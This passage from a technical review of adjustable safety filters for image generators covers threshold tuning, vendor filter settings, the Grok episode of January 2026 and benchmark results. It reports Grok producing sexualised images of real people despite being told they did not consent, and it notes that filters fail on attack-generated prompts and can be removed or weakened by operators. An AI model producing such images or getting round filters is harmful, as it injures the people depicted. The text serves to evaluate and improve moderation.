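Moving the threshold from 0.19 to 0.17 raises recall by 7 points and the ordinary false positive rate by 3 points. If only 1% of a million images violate the policy and these rates hold, the lower threshold catches 700 more violations and wrongly flags 29,700 more permitted images, or about 42 for each additional violation caught. A children's service might accept that, but a publisher of medical textbooks probably would not.

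The operator should choose the threshold on one half of the examples and measure the result on the other half, because a threshold will usually perform better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones. Small samples also leave the measured rates uncertain. If the filter catches 180 of 200 violating images, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 93%. If it flags none of 2,000 permitted images, its false positive rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1,500 in every million permitted images.

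A new concept without examples has no calibrated threshold. Copying the threshold of another entry is a guess, since each concept has its own baseline similarity. Even without violating images, the operator can limit false alarms, for example by choosing the score that only 0.1% of ordinary requests exceed, but recall remains unknown. A language model can write violating prompts to help estimate recall, although CoPro's odd labels suggest that a person should read them first.

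### Testing, logging and rolling back

An operator can first test a new threshold by recording what it would block, without actually blocking anything. Once the threshold is live, the log should include the policy version, the scores and the entry responsible for each block. If refusals suddenly double, the operator can see which entry caused the rise and restore the previous version.

Microsoft gives similar advice to customers of Foundry, its cloud platform for AI models. A new configuration takes effect immediately, so Microsoft recommends testing changes away from the live service. It also recommends repeating the measurements after every change. Customers save each configuration under a name, so they can roll back by reassigning the old one.

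Operators can easily move a threshold in the wrong direction. On Microsoft's platform, a high severity threshold blocks only the most severe content. Yet Microsoft tells customers to "start restrictive" by beginning with higher thresholds and adjusting downward, which, taken literally, means starting with the most lenient setting. Its overview of these controls also labels the low threshold "least restrictive", although that threshold flags the most content. Testing a few images with known labels would reveal the mistake.

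A model upgrade calls for the same tests. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers its Gemini text models, explains that the adjustable filters are not versioned separately from the model. A customer who moves to a new model may therefore get a different filter with the same settings.

### A million prompts

A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1% violate its policy. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

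| | Prompts | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 941,500 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags (15%) are correct. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each flag, checking them all would take about 490 hours. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

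Sending the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check could help. If this check confirmed 95% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms, it would leave 8,550 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones. About 78% of the remaining flags would be correct, but overall recall would fall to 85.5%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because they may well misclassify the same prompts.

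The 1,000 missed violations are harder to study than the false alarms. They make up about one in 940 of the prompts that passed, so a moderator who read 1,000 of those at random would expect to find about one. The moderator should find more by reading prompts that scored just under the threshold, but will not find violations that the filter scored as harmless.

### False alarms on a long list

A low error rate for each concept can still add up to a high one for the list. Suppose a filter has 578 concepts, as Latent Guard did in its main tests, and each one wrongly fires on 0.1% of permitted prompts. If the errors are independent, the chance that a permitted prompt triggers at least one concept is

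1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁷⁸ ≈ 0.44

The filter would flag 44% of permitted prompts. With 17 concepts, as in Stable Diffusion's filter, it would flag only 1.7%.

The true share of permitted prompts flagged should be lower than 44%, because errors on different concepts overlap. A harmless prompt about a butcher cutting meat might trigger "stabbing", "murder" and "dismemberment", but the user gets only one refusal. The 578 concepts together produce 57.8 false matches per 100 permitted prompts. If each wrongly flagged prompt triggered five concepts on average, the filter would flag 11.6% of permitted prompts.

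The individual false positive rates don't show how much the concepts' errors overlap, so the operator has to measure the rate for the whole list. One sample of permitted prompts is enough, and recording which concepts fire will show which ones cause the most false positives. Testing each concept separately would require tens of thousands of examples, because keeping the total at 5% with independent errors would allow each concept to fire wrongly on only about one permitted prompt in 11,000.

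### What customers of commercial services can set

Companies that pay to use a hosted image model usually get a few preset filter levels instead of thresholds. OpenAI's image API has two, the default "auto" and the less restrictive "low". OpenAI filters all prompts and images at both levels. When it blocks a request, the error may include the stage (input or output) and broad categories such as "sexual" or "violence", but OpenAI does not reveal the scores. Customers can compare the two levels on their own examples, but cannot choose a setting between them.

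Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three blocking levels for Imagen, with the middle one as the default. A separate setting controls whether images may show people of all ages, only adults, or no people. Customers can also request scores for attributes such as "Firearms & Weapons" and "Violence", rounded to one decimal place. However, Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* states that blocked images come back without scores, which an operator would need to investigate false alarms. Google also does not release the scores of some internal filters.

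Customers may need Google's permission to use some of Imagen's settings. Google directs customers who want to modify a safety threshold to their account team. It also warns app developers that it may have to review and approve their use case before they can generate people or faces.

These settings are being phased out. Google's *Firebase.AI.ImagenSafetySettings* lists all Imagen models as deprecated, with a shutdown as early as June 2026, and recommends Gemini's image models instead. For those models, Google forbids some content, including sexually explicit images and hate speech. It also mentions filters that customers can configure, but describes no levels for them. A request can fail because the Gemini model refuses it or because a separate filter blocks it. The API reports these differently, so an operator who logs only the filter's blocks will miss the model's refusals.

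Microsoft gives customers more control. Its filters grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can set the blocking threshold at low, medium or high for each category, with separate settings for prompts and outputs. Customers can also add lists of blocked words. They need Microsoft's approval to turn a category off or to have the filter report violations without blocking them. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. Customers therefore need approval to run the silent test described above, but without it they can still set the threshold at high and see which requests the filter graded low or medium.

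| Service | Levels of strictness | Other controls | Needs approval | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image API | Two | None described | No approval route described | Filtering of all prompts and images |
| Google's Imagen (deprecated) | Three | Whether people may appear, and of what age | Some threshold changes, and sometimes images of people | Some blocking at every level |
| Microsoft's Foundry | Three for each of four harms | Lists of blocked words | Turning off a harm filter, or reporting without blocking | The four harm filters, unless Microsoft approves |

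Defaults also vary within one company. For its Azure OpenAI image models, Microsoft sets all four categories to medium and also checks prompts for public figures, deceptive images of political candidates, and studio characters. For image models deployed through its serverless API, it sets the default to low, which blocks more than medium.

Severity levels cannot express many of the policies described earlier. Microsoft grades images of genocide in historical or educational settings as medium and non-realistic violence as low. A news archive would have to set the threshold at high to permit the historical images. That setting would also permit the non-realistic images, as well as other content graded medium, such as images of domestic violence.

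A customer can run a separate filter alongside the provider's, for example to add a rule for a children's product. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* suggests giving a small, fast Gemini model the customer's own written policy and having it check prompts and outputs. This can only make the service stricter, because the provider's filter still blocks whatever it blocked before. A nursing course, for instance, could not use a second filter to allow images that the provider blocks.

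### Grok's rule changes in January 2026

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, changed its image rules twice within two weeks under public pressure. A new feature let users of the social network X alter photographs, and many used it to create images of undressed women and children. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported on 3 January that a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". By 9 January, users on X needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The standalone Grok app still let people generate images without one.

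Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January, the British media regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X under a law that allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

X announced stricter rules on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes X as saying it had taken "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal. Adjustable filters suit a rule that depends on location, but X did not explain how it enforced the change. It may have edited a list, rewritten an instruction or retrained a model.

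The new rules reduced the problem but did not end it. Gizmodo noted that they differed depending on whether a user tagged the Grok account or opened the Grok tab on X. A week after the announcement, Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that people were still using Grok to make sexually explicit images. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it still produced some sexualised images of people, even after they warned it that the subjects did not consent. Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. A service has to test every route to the generator to know whether a new policy is in force.

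### Who should be able to adjust a filter

Adjustable filters let operators correct mistakes and account for local differences. With an editable list of blocked words, an operator could fix Midjourney's refusal of the word "cervix" in seconds. A single global policy would have to either ban images of cannabis leaves in Canada, where the drug is legal, or allow them in countries where it is illegal.

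An operator who can correct a filter can also weaken it, for instance by deleting an entry because it annoys paying users. Operators can also add entries to censor. A politician's name on the list may prevent faked election images, or it may protect the politician from satire, and the filter works the same way in both cases. Rando and colleagues warned that someone could repurpose an undisclosed concept list for censorship, because users would have no way to check what it blocks.

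On open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the person running the model also controls the filter. Stable Diffusion's filter is separate code that a user can leave out. Rando and colleagues argue that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent far more misuse than any filter on the output. This protection stays with the weights, although further training can undo it. It also applies to every product built on the model, so a nursing course could not get an exception.

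One proposal is to set minimum rules that no operator can change. Commercial providers already have some rules like this. For example, Google does not let customers configure Gemini's protection against child sexual abuse material. Above that minimum, a service can give different people different amounts of control. In Microsoft's Copilot, users can turn off harmful content protection only if an administrator has enabled the option, though Microsoft says the setting does not affect images.

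It is hard to decide who should set the minimum. X's rule on bikini images applied only where the law already prohibited them. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, objected that X acted only after the abuse had occurred, and called for enforceable laws instead of reactive safeguards by platforms. Such laws could bind companies that offer a service, but would be much harder to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home.

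A service can also document its filter publicly. Rando and colleagues want this documentation to include an up-to-date record of known failures, like the databases that list software vulnerabilities, and a contact for people who find new failures. They answer the objection that this helps attackers with a principle from computer security, that a well-designed system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. Similarity filters do not meet that standard yet, so a service may have good reason to keep its exact thresholds private. It could still publish its rules and its measured error rates for each category.

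An audit log would help when a policy changes, because it records who changed an entry or threshold, when and why, and what the old value was. When Ofcom investigated X, it wanted to know what had gone wrong and what the company was doing to fix it, and such a log would provide some of that information. The log would be of little use if only the operator could read it, or if the operator could edit it afterwards. Including users' prompts in the log also creates a privacy risk, which operators can reduce by replacing names with hashed identifiers, as OpenAI already recommends for requests to its image API.

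## How well filters follow a changed policy

Developers of adjustable filters promise that a new rule takes effect quickly, but that is only useful if the filter's decisions then change as the rule requires. A vision-language model can receive a rewritten policy with the next request and still judge images as it did before, while a classifier may take weeks to retrain but then apply the new rule well.

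### The time and labour of a policy change

The table compares retraining a fine-tuned classifier with the three kinds of edit that can replace it.

| Change | Labelling it needs | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete a concept | None for the edit, some examples to set a threshold | Not timed, but needs only a pass through the text encoder |
| Reword a written policy | None for the edit, some examples to test it | Not timed, but applies from the next request |
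| Relabel stored examples | Every stored example that the new rule affects | Estimated at minutes to hours |
| Retrain a model | Usually thousands of examples | Training measured at about 2.5 hours, whole process estimated at days to weeks |

Chen and colleagues estimated both figures without measuring them. The relabelling estimate depends on how fast the system can re-index the library. The retraining estimate covers collecting data, labelling it and experimenting with models.

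The training itself is short. Song and colleagues report that the first stage of training PolicyShiftGuard, with 3,000 labelled examples, took 1.7 hours on four A100 graphics processors. The second stage, with 3,816, took 33 minutes for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. Most of the days or weeks must therefore go into labelling and testing.

Labelling can also be fast if the operator has prepared for it. Song and colleagues' collection records 53 facts about each of its 8,973 pictures. If a new rule depends only on those facts, such as whether a picture shows swimwear, the operator can relabel the whole collection by editing one program, and could have a retrained model the same day. A rule about a newly protected cartoon character would take longer, because the models would have to examine every picture again.

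Relabelling a library can also be slow. At 30 seconds each, the roughly 8,000 cases affected by the policy change in Lu and colleagues' test would take about 67 hours to relabel, not counting time spent reading cases whose labels stay the same. The operator avoids retraining and redeploying the filter, but moderators still have to judge the cases. Correcting a single mistake is quicker, since a moderator can add one labelled example in about a minute.

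After any of these changes, the operator needs a test set labelled under the new policy. Running the test is quick. For example, the larger PolicyShiftGuard model judged 2,000 cases in 12 to 13 minutes on one A100.

### SafeEditBench: the same pictures under five policies

In March 2026, Piao and colleagues published SafeEditBench, which measures whether a model's verdicts change with the policy. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and made a copy of each with only the unsafe part replaced. People then labelled every image under five policies written by Google's Gemini.

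The most permissive policy, L1, allows every picture in the set. L2 allows sexual content but forbids gratuitous gore and the promotion of self-harm. L3 resembles the rules of an ordinary platform. L4 forbids displays of extreme wealth and health advice that the state has not approved. L5 is the code of an imaginary theocracy and forbids nude statues and all kissing. The share of pictures that break the policy rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

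Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They also tried reinforcement learning. The columns give F1, except for L1, which gives accuracy because F1 has no meaning where nothing violates the policy.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
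| Fine-tuned on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The zeros for the model fine-tuned on L1 mean that it caught no violations. It was still right about the safe pictures, which make up 41% of the set even under L5. This model is also an extreme case because its training data contained no violations. Almost any model trained on data with only one answer will learn to give that answer, and no operator would fine-tune a filter on such data.

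Fine-tuning on L5 is closer to what a real service might do, and it did much less damage. The model gained 14 points on L5 and lost 7 on L1, while its scores on the other three policies changed by less than 4. The loss on L2 was only 1.4 points, although Piao and colleagues describe the losses on L1 and L2 as severe. Fine-tuning on L4 did more harm, lowering the score on L5 by 12 points. Reinforcement learning on L5 changed the scores little, including the score on L5.

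The test is too small to measure differences of a few points reliably. The paper mentions both 128 images and 62 pairs, but the L1 scores all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 118. With 118 pictures, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 9 points either way. High scores on L5 are also easy to get, since a filter that blocked every picture would have an F1 of 74 there, higher than the untuned model's.

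QwenGuard-7B, a fine-tuned model from the LlavaGuard family, shows a larger effect. It scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark, where the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.1. On SafeEditBench the order reversed, with 32.8 for QwenGuard and 48.7 for the untuned model. Plain averages of the five policy scores, 36.1 and 49.3, differ from these overall scores but give the same order. The difference was clearest under L1, a policy that allowed all 118 pictures. QwenGuard was wrong about 99 of them, compared with 62 for the untuned model.

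How much of this is due to fine-tuning depends on which model QwenGuard started from. Qwen2-VL-7B, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 36.7 overall, only about 4 points more than QwenGuard. QwenGuard beat the older model under the three strictest policies but did far worse under L1, where its accuracy was 16%, compared with 65% for the older model. If QwenGuard started from the older model, fine-tuning mainly made the filter stricter, regardless of what the policy allowed.

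The models that Piao and colleagues trained to follow policies did not clearly improve on the untuned model either. Reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's data gave a score of 45.6, and adding edited pictures raised it to 49.4, less than a point above the untuned model. PolicyShiftGuard's larger model later scored 61.7 on the same benchmark in Song and colleagues' tests. Its training on opposing policies for the same picture seems to help even with policies from another source.

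### PolicyShiftBench and the Policy Shift Score

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, has 2,000 cases built from 265 images. Each case pairs an image with a bundle of seven policies, and half the cases are violations. An image appears in about 7.5 cases on average, and nearly every image counts as a violation in some cases and is permitted in others.

Ordinary accuracy can hide a filter that ignores the policy, so Song and colleagues defined the Policy Shift Score. They group the cases by picture x and by the risk category c whose policy changes. Within a group, they take every pair of cases with different correct verdicts. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both cases right. The score for the group is

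s(x, c) = (pairs with both verdicts right) / (all pairs whose correct verdicts differ)

and the Policy Shift Score is the average of s over all groups that contain at least one such pair, multiplied here by 100.

Suppose an anatomy drawing appears under four nudity policies, two that permit it and two that block it. Matching each policy that permits it with each that blocks it gives four pairs. A filter that correctly permits the drawing twice but blocks it only once gets three of its four verdicts right. It gets both verdicts right in only two of the four pairs, so the group scores 50. A filter that always blocks the drawing gets half its verdicts right and scores 0.

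A filter that answered each case at random would get both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time and score about 25. Scores well below 25 therefore come from giving the same answer under both policies rather than from guessing.

In the table, "familiar" policies are the 16 in PolicyShiftGuard's training data, and "new" policies are 12 that were not in it. The distinction matters only for the PolicyShiftGuard models.

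| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Average accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51.4% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 44.6% | 49.9% | 47.2% | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 54.5% | 50.7% | 52.6% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 67.8% | 45.5 |
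| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | 73.8% | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | Not measured |

Llama Guard 4, Meta's general-purpose safety model, hardly responded to the policies. On the familiar half, its accuracy and F1 imply that it blocked about 20% of the violations and 16% of the permitted cases. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, blocked about 97% of both. The two models had almost the same Policy Shift Score on that half (2.0), although F1 was 29.2 for Llama Guard 4 and 65.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

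ShieldGemma 2 may have been at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it to check one policy per request and the benchmark supplies seven. That does not explain why general models of a similar size also did badly. The score for untuned Qwen2.5-VL models rose with size, from 4.8 at 7 billion parameters to 9.4 at 32 billion and 27.4 at 72 billion, but even the highest score was barely above what a coin toss would achieve.

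PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 16 points more accurate than Gemini on familiar policies, but Gemini, which had no special training for this task, was 8 points more accurate on new ones. This comparison matters most to an operator about to write a new rule.

One policy accounts for that second gap. It covers a page where customers upload identity documents, and it blocks every picture that does not show an identity document or bank card. All the privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training blocked such documents instead. Under the new policy, PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in only 15% of 150 cases, compared with 92% for Gemini. On the other 850 new-policy cases, PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in 79.5% and Gemini in 75.9%. The trained model can apply an unfamiliar rule that resembles those in its training, but it largely failed on one that reversed them.

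Those 150 cases probably have little effect on the Policy Shift Score. The new half of the benchmark has only one privacy policy, so the verdict on a picture cannot change from one privacy policy to another. An operator comparing filters should also look at accuracy in each category.

The second stage of PolicyShiftGuard's training raised the larger model's Policy Shift Score on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. An operator who switches among a few familiar policies might prefer the model from the first stage.

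The test has only 265 images, so small differences between models mean little. When Song and colleagues repeated it, scores usually varied by less than a point, but every repeat used the same images. Allowing for the choice of images, a score near 50 could plausibly be off by about 6 points. That could explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not the much larger gap between Llama Guard 4 and PolicyShiftGuard-7B.

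Some errors may come from the benchmark itself. For example, the social media policy on nudity allows medical content, but the program that sets the correct verdict makes no exception for exposed genitals in medical pictures. Reviewers who saw the official verdicts judged 95% of them reasonable. People who had to decide for themselves were right 89% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than PolicyShiftGuard-7B.

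### CaseLaw: a revision that moved a fifth of the labels

Lu and colleagues tested a policy change on 50,000 public social media posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators graded each post as safe, low, medium or high risk. The researchers then added four exemptions that moved qualifying posts to a lower risk level, including exemptions for posts that only explain the law and for factual posts about one individual. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total.

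The case library and the training data came from 40,000 of the posts, and the test used another 5,000. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels. The last column is an estimate of how each method did on the posts whose labels changed.

| Method | Precision and recall, old policy | Precision and recall, new policy | Changed posts right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model given the policy | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% | 31% |
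| General model with a fixed library | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% | 22% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% | 16% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% | 79% |

The estimate assumes that each method did as well as before on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same. For CaseLaw, those posts would contribute 0.8 × 83.9 = 67.1 points of recall. The other 15.7 points would then come from the remaining 20% of posts, which means CaseLaw graded about 79% of them correctly. This is rough because it treats recall averaged over the four levels as the share of all posts graded correctly, but it indicates that relabelling the library changed most of the verdicts that needed to change.

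The fine-tuned model's fall of 11 to 12 points is probably not evidence against retrained classifiers. Lu and colleagues gave CaseLaw's library the revised labels and deliberately withheld them from the fixed library. They do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model or updated Class-RAG's examples, but both did almost as badly on the changed posts as the method with the fixed library, which suggests that neither received the new labels.

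If so, the experiment compares an updated filter with outdated ones. It supports the claim that an operator can change CaseLaw's verdicts by relabelling cases, but it does not show that CaseLaw follows a new policy better than a classifier retrained on the same labels. Under the old policy, when every trained method had the right labels, the fine-tuned model was about 7 points behind CaseLaw, and retraining might well return the gap to roughly that size.

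The general model in the first row received the policy as text, but it graded only about half the posts correctly even before the revision. On changed posts, it graded an estimated 31% correctly, which is not much better than guessing among four levels.

With 5,000 test posts, chance can account for only a point or two of these differences. The result may not apply to other subjects, because the posts cover only one. The exemptions only loosened the policy, so the experiment does not show how well CaseLaw enforces a new prohibition. The relabelling was also probably more complete than it would be in practice, because the dataset already included a revised label for every post, whereas moderators who search a library for affected cases will miss some.

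### Nobody has run the same test on a concept list

None of these experiments includes a filter with a concept list, such as Latent Guard. No published study appears to have edited a concept list and then measured both the requests the filter newly blocks and those it newly permits.

The results for vision-language models do not apply to filters that score each entry separately, because those models can fail to follow a change in the wording of their policy. Deleting an entry from such a filter removes its effect, although a neighbouring entry may still block the request.

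The evidence that filters follow a changed policy is better for additions than for deletions. Latent Guard handled concepts added after training about as well as the original ones. But when Liu and colleagues cut its concept list to a tenth of its size, it still blocked more than half of the prompts written for deleted concepts. Deleting a single concept would probably unblock an even smaller share of its prompts, because more similar concepts would remain on the list.

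Chen and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels comes closest to testing both new blocks and new permissions, although it changed a library of examples. In that experiment, too, new blocks worked far better than new permissions.

A version of the Policy Shift Score would suit concept lists well. Researchers could run each prompt with an entry on the list and again without it, and count the pair only if the filter blocked the prompt with the entry and permitted it without. CoPro records the concept behind each unsafe prompt, but these labels would not be enough, because a prompt written for "stabbing" may also be about murder. If "murder" is still on the list, the filter should keep blocking that prompt. People would have to decide, for each prompt, whether the shorter list still covers it.

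## Accuracy, false alarms and cost under a fixed policy

A service whose policy never changes gains nothing from an editable list, so it would choose an adjustable filter only if it were about as accurate as a fine-tuned classifier and as cheap to run. Liu and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. Alongside Latent Guard, they trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, frozen CLIP encoder and CoPro prompts, but it labelled prompts only as "safe" or "unsafe". They then tested both on two prompt collections not used to train either.

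| Accuracy | Latent Guard, 578 concepts | Classifier trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe Diffusion* | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| I2P++ | 70.1% | 65.4% |

Latent Guard scored 5.7 and 4.7 points higher. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which makes the layer focus on concepts. The cheerful tone of CoPro's safe prompts may also contribute, since a plain classifier can separate safe from unsafe prompts by tone alone, while Latent Guard also has to match each prompt to its concept.

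So a list need not reduce accuracy when the training data are equal. In practice the data would rarely be equal, because a company with a settled policy can spend its whole budget on labelled examples of exactly what it wants to block. The experiment did not cover classifiers trained on a much larger collection, or classifiers tested on the categories they were built for.

### Latent Guard against classifiers trained on other data

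In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran Latent Guard and two fixed filters on the same 4,616 prompts. Of these, 2,216 were risky prompts from the collection by Zhang and colleagues, and 2,400 were harmless ones adapted from COCO captions. The fixed filters were OpenAI's moderation service and NSFW-T, an open classifier fine-tuned from DistilBERT, a small language model. The last column is calculated from the first two.

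| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1% of prompts are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 15.6% | 4% |
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.8% | 9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.0% | 0.2% | 59% |

These three filters balance missed prompts against false alarms very differently, so we can't tell from the table which is the best detector. With a higher threshold, NSFW-T might match Latent Guard's false positive rate and still catch more risky prompts. Some of the misses are also due to policy differences, because the risky prompts include company logos and cartoon characters, which a general moderation service has little reason to block. An operator could add these to Latent Guard's concept list, but Kim and colleagues tested it with its predefined concepts and default threshold.

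The study mainly examined dialect, using GPT-5.4 to rewrite every prompt in five varieties of English before running the filters again. NSFW-T's false positive rate rose to 32.4% for African American English and 43.8% for Chicano English. Its score for a harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 after the rewrite. Latent Guard's false positive rate rose only to 8.1% for African American English and 8.6% for Singaporean English, and it fell for two of the five varieties.

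Random typing errors had a different effect. When Kim and colleagues added enough of them to move a prompt's embedding as far as the dialect did, Latent Guard flagged 6% to 9% of harmless prompts, around twice its normal rate. NSFW-T's rate barely changed. A filter that works on embeddings can evidently flag a harmless prompt because it is misspelled.

The fixed classifier had one clear advantage here, because more training data corrected its error. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on their own prompts. When they trained it only on standard English, its false positive rate for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. The gap fell to about 0.1 points when dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data. Editing Latent Guard's concept list would not correct such an error, which comes from how the encoder and the trained layer process the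 prompt.

When Liu, Zhang and Long tested Wukong, they also tested Latent Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and a classifier that its developer had fine-tuned on 14,317 Reddit posts. Latent Guard had a lower AUC than both the service and the classifier on every collection, even CoPro, where it scored 0.744, against 0.807 for the classifier and 0.838 for the service.

Part of that gap looks like an artefact. Latent Guard's AUC equals its recall to four decimal places on all three collections. This happens when somebody computes the AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, and averages recall over safe and unsafe items. The other two filters got credit for their full range of scores. Average recall treats all three alike:

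| Collection | Latent Guard | Fine-tuned classifier | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong's own | 69.3% | 70.9% | 69.8% |
| CoPro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| I2P | 61.6% | 72.3% | 72.4% |

On this measure, the filters score nearly the same on the two prompt collections written by language models, but Latent Guard is 11 points behind on I2P. The I2P result should matter most to a service because its prompts come from real users.

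All three did badly on prompts from attack software. On three sets, Latent Guard's AUC was between 0.35 and 0.38, the classifier's between 0.43 and 0.60, and OpenAI's between 0.58 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The 0.91 that Liu and colleagues measured on adversarial text came from a different kind of test, which mixed adversarial prompts with ordinary safe ones. In the Wukong test, every prompt apparently came from an attack, and the filter had to tell which of them had produced an unsafe picture.

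### Steering against trained alternatives

Steering methods show a similar trade-off. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compare Safe Latent Diffusion, which follows an editable text list, with PromptGuard, which adds a trained set of vectors to the prompt's embedding. Among standard English prompts that had produced an unsafe image, 61% to 66% still did so with Safe Latent Diffusion and 12% to 14% with PromptGuard, depending on the group of prompts. But PromptGuard made images match their prompts substantially less well for 20% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Safe Latent Diffusion.

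For a policy that covers several categories and never changes, fine-tuning the generator looks like the better choice, provided that the operator picks the method carefully. Zhang and colleagues tested defences against pornographic, violent, disturbing and illegal content at once, and found that the training-free methods often let more of it through than the fine-tuned ones. They also used a CLIP score to measure how well images matched ordinary prompts. The unmodified generator scored 30.97 and SAFREE, a training-free method, scored 29.99. Among the fine-tuned methods, TRCE scored 30.48 but MACE only 25.08.

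### Finished images: UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (2024) tests filters that check finished images. It has 10,146 pictures in 11 categories, half from the web and half AI-generated, and annotators judged 40% of them unsafe. Piao and colleagues later reported scores for ShieldGemma 2 and SafeGuard-VL on nine of the categories, next to the published scores of older filters. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. MultiHeaded is the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* that Das and colleagues compared with Espresso.

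| Category | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | MultiHeaded | ShieldGemma 2 | SafeGuard-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 62.4 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| Shocking | – | – | 74.9 | 43.9 | 79.0 |
| Political | – | – | 60.0 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Violence | – | – | 42.6 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| Hate | – | – | 29.2 | 24.1 | 50.6 |
| Illegal activity | – | – | – | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| Self-harm | – | – | – | 15.0 | 55.2 |
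| Deception | – | – | – | 45.2 | 66.7 |
| Spam | – | – | – | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Overall | – | – | – | 47.3 | 72.2 |

A dash means that the filter has no matching category. The specialised filters do well on sexual content but have dashes in most other rows. This doesn't matter for a service that only needs to block nudity. An operator could try to fill the gaps in the Stable Diffusion filter by adding words to its list, but nobody did that here.

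Of the three older filters, Stable Diffusion's is the adjustable one, and it scores highest on sexual content. But on AI-generated images, the kind a text-to-image service has to judge, MultiHeaded scored 81.5, the Stable Diffusion filter 72.7 and NudeNet 59.6. MultiHeaded's lead of about nine points over the Stable Diffusion filter came from being trained only on generated images. The other two filters had trouble with nudity in an artistic style and with several small pictures arranged in a grid.

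Two filters that accept a written policy differ widely in accuracy. SafeGuard-VL beat every filter in the table in every category, while ShieldGemma 2 did much worse. ShieldGemma 2's overall score of 47.3 is below the roughly 57 a filter would get on the full collection by flagging every picture.

Xu and colleagues compared SafeVision with eight open classifiers and a commercial service on six sets of unsafe images. On sexual images, SafeVision scored 96.9%, against 88.3% for Microsoft's Azure service and 85.2% for the best open classifier. Several classifiers scored 0% on categories they weren't trained on, such as cigarettes or weapons. If the sets had included safe images, a classifier that flagged nothing would still have scored above 0% by getting those right. The scores must therefore be recall, which means the test didn't measure false alarms.

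### The CoPro comparison of November 2026

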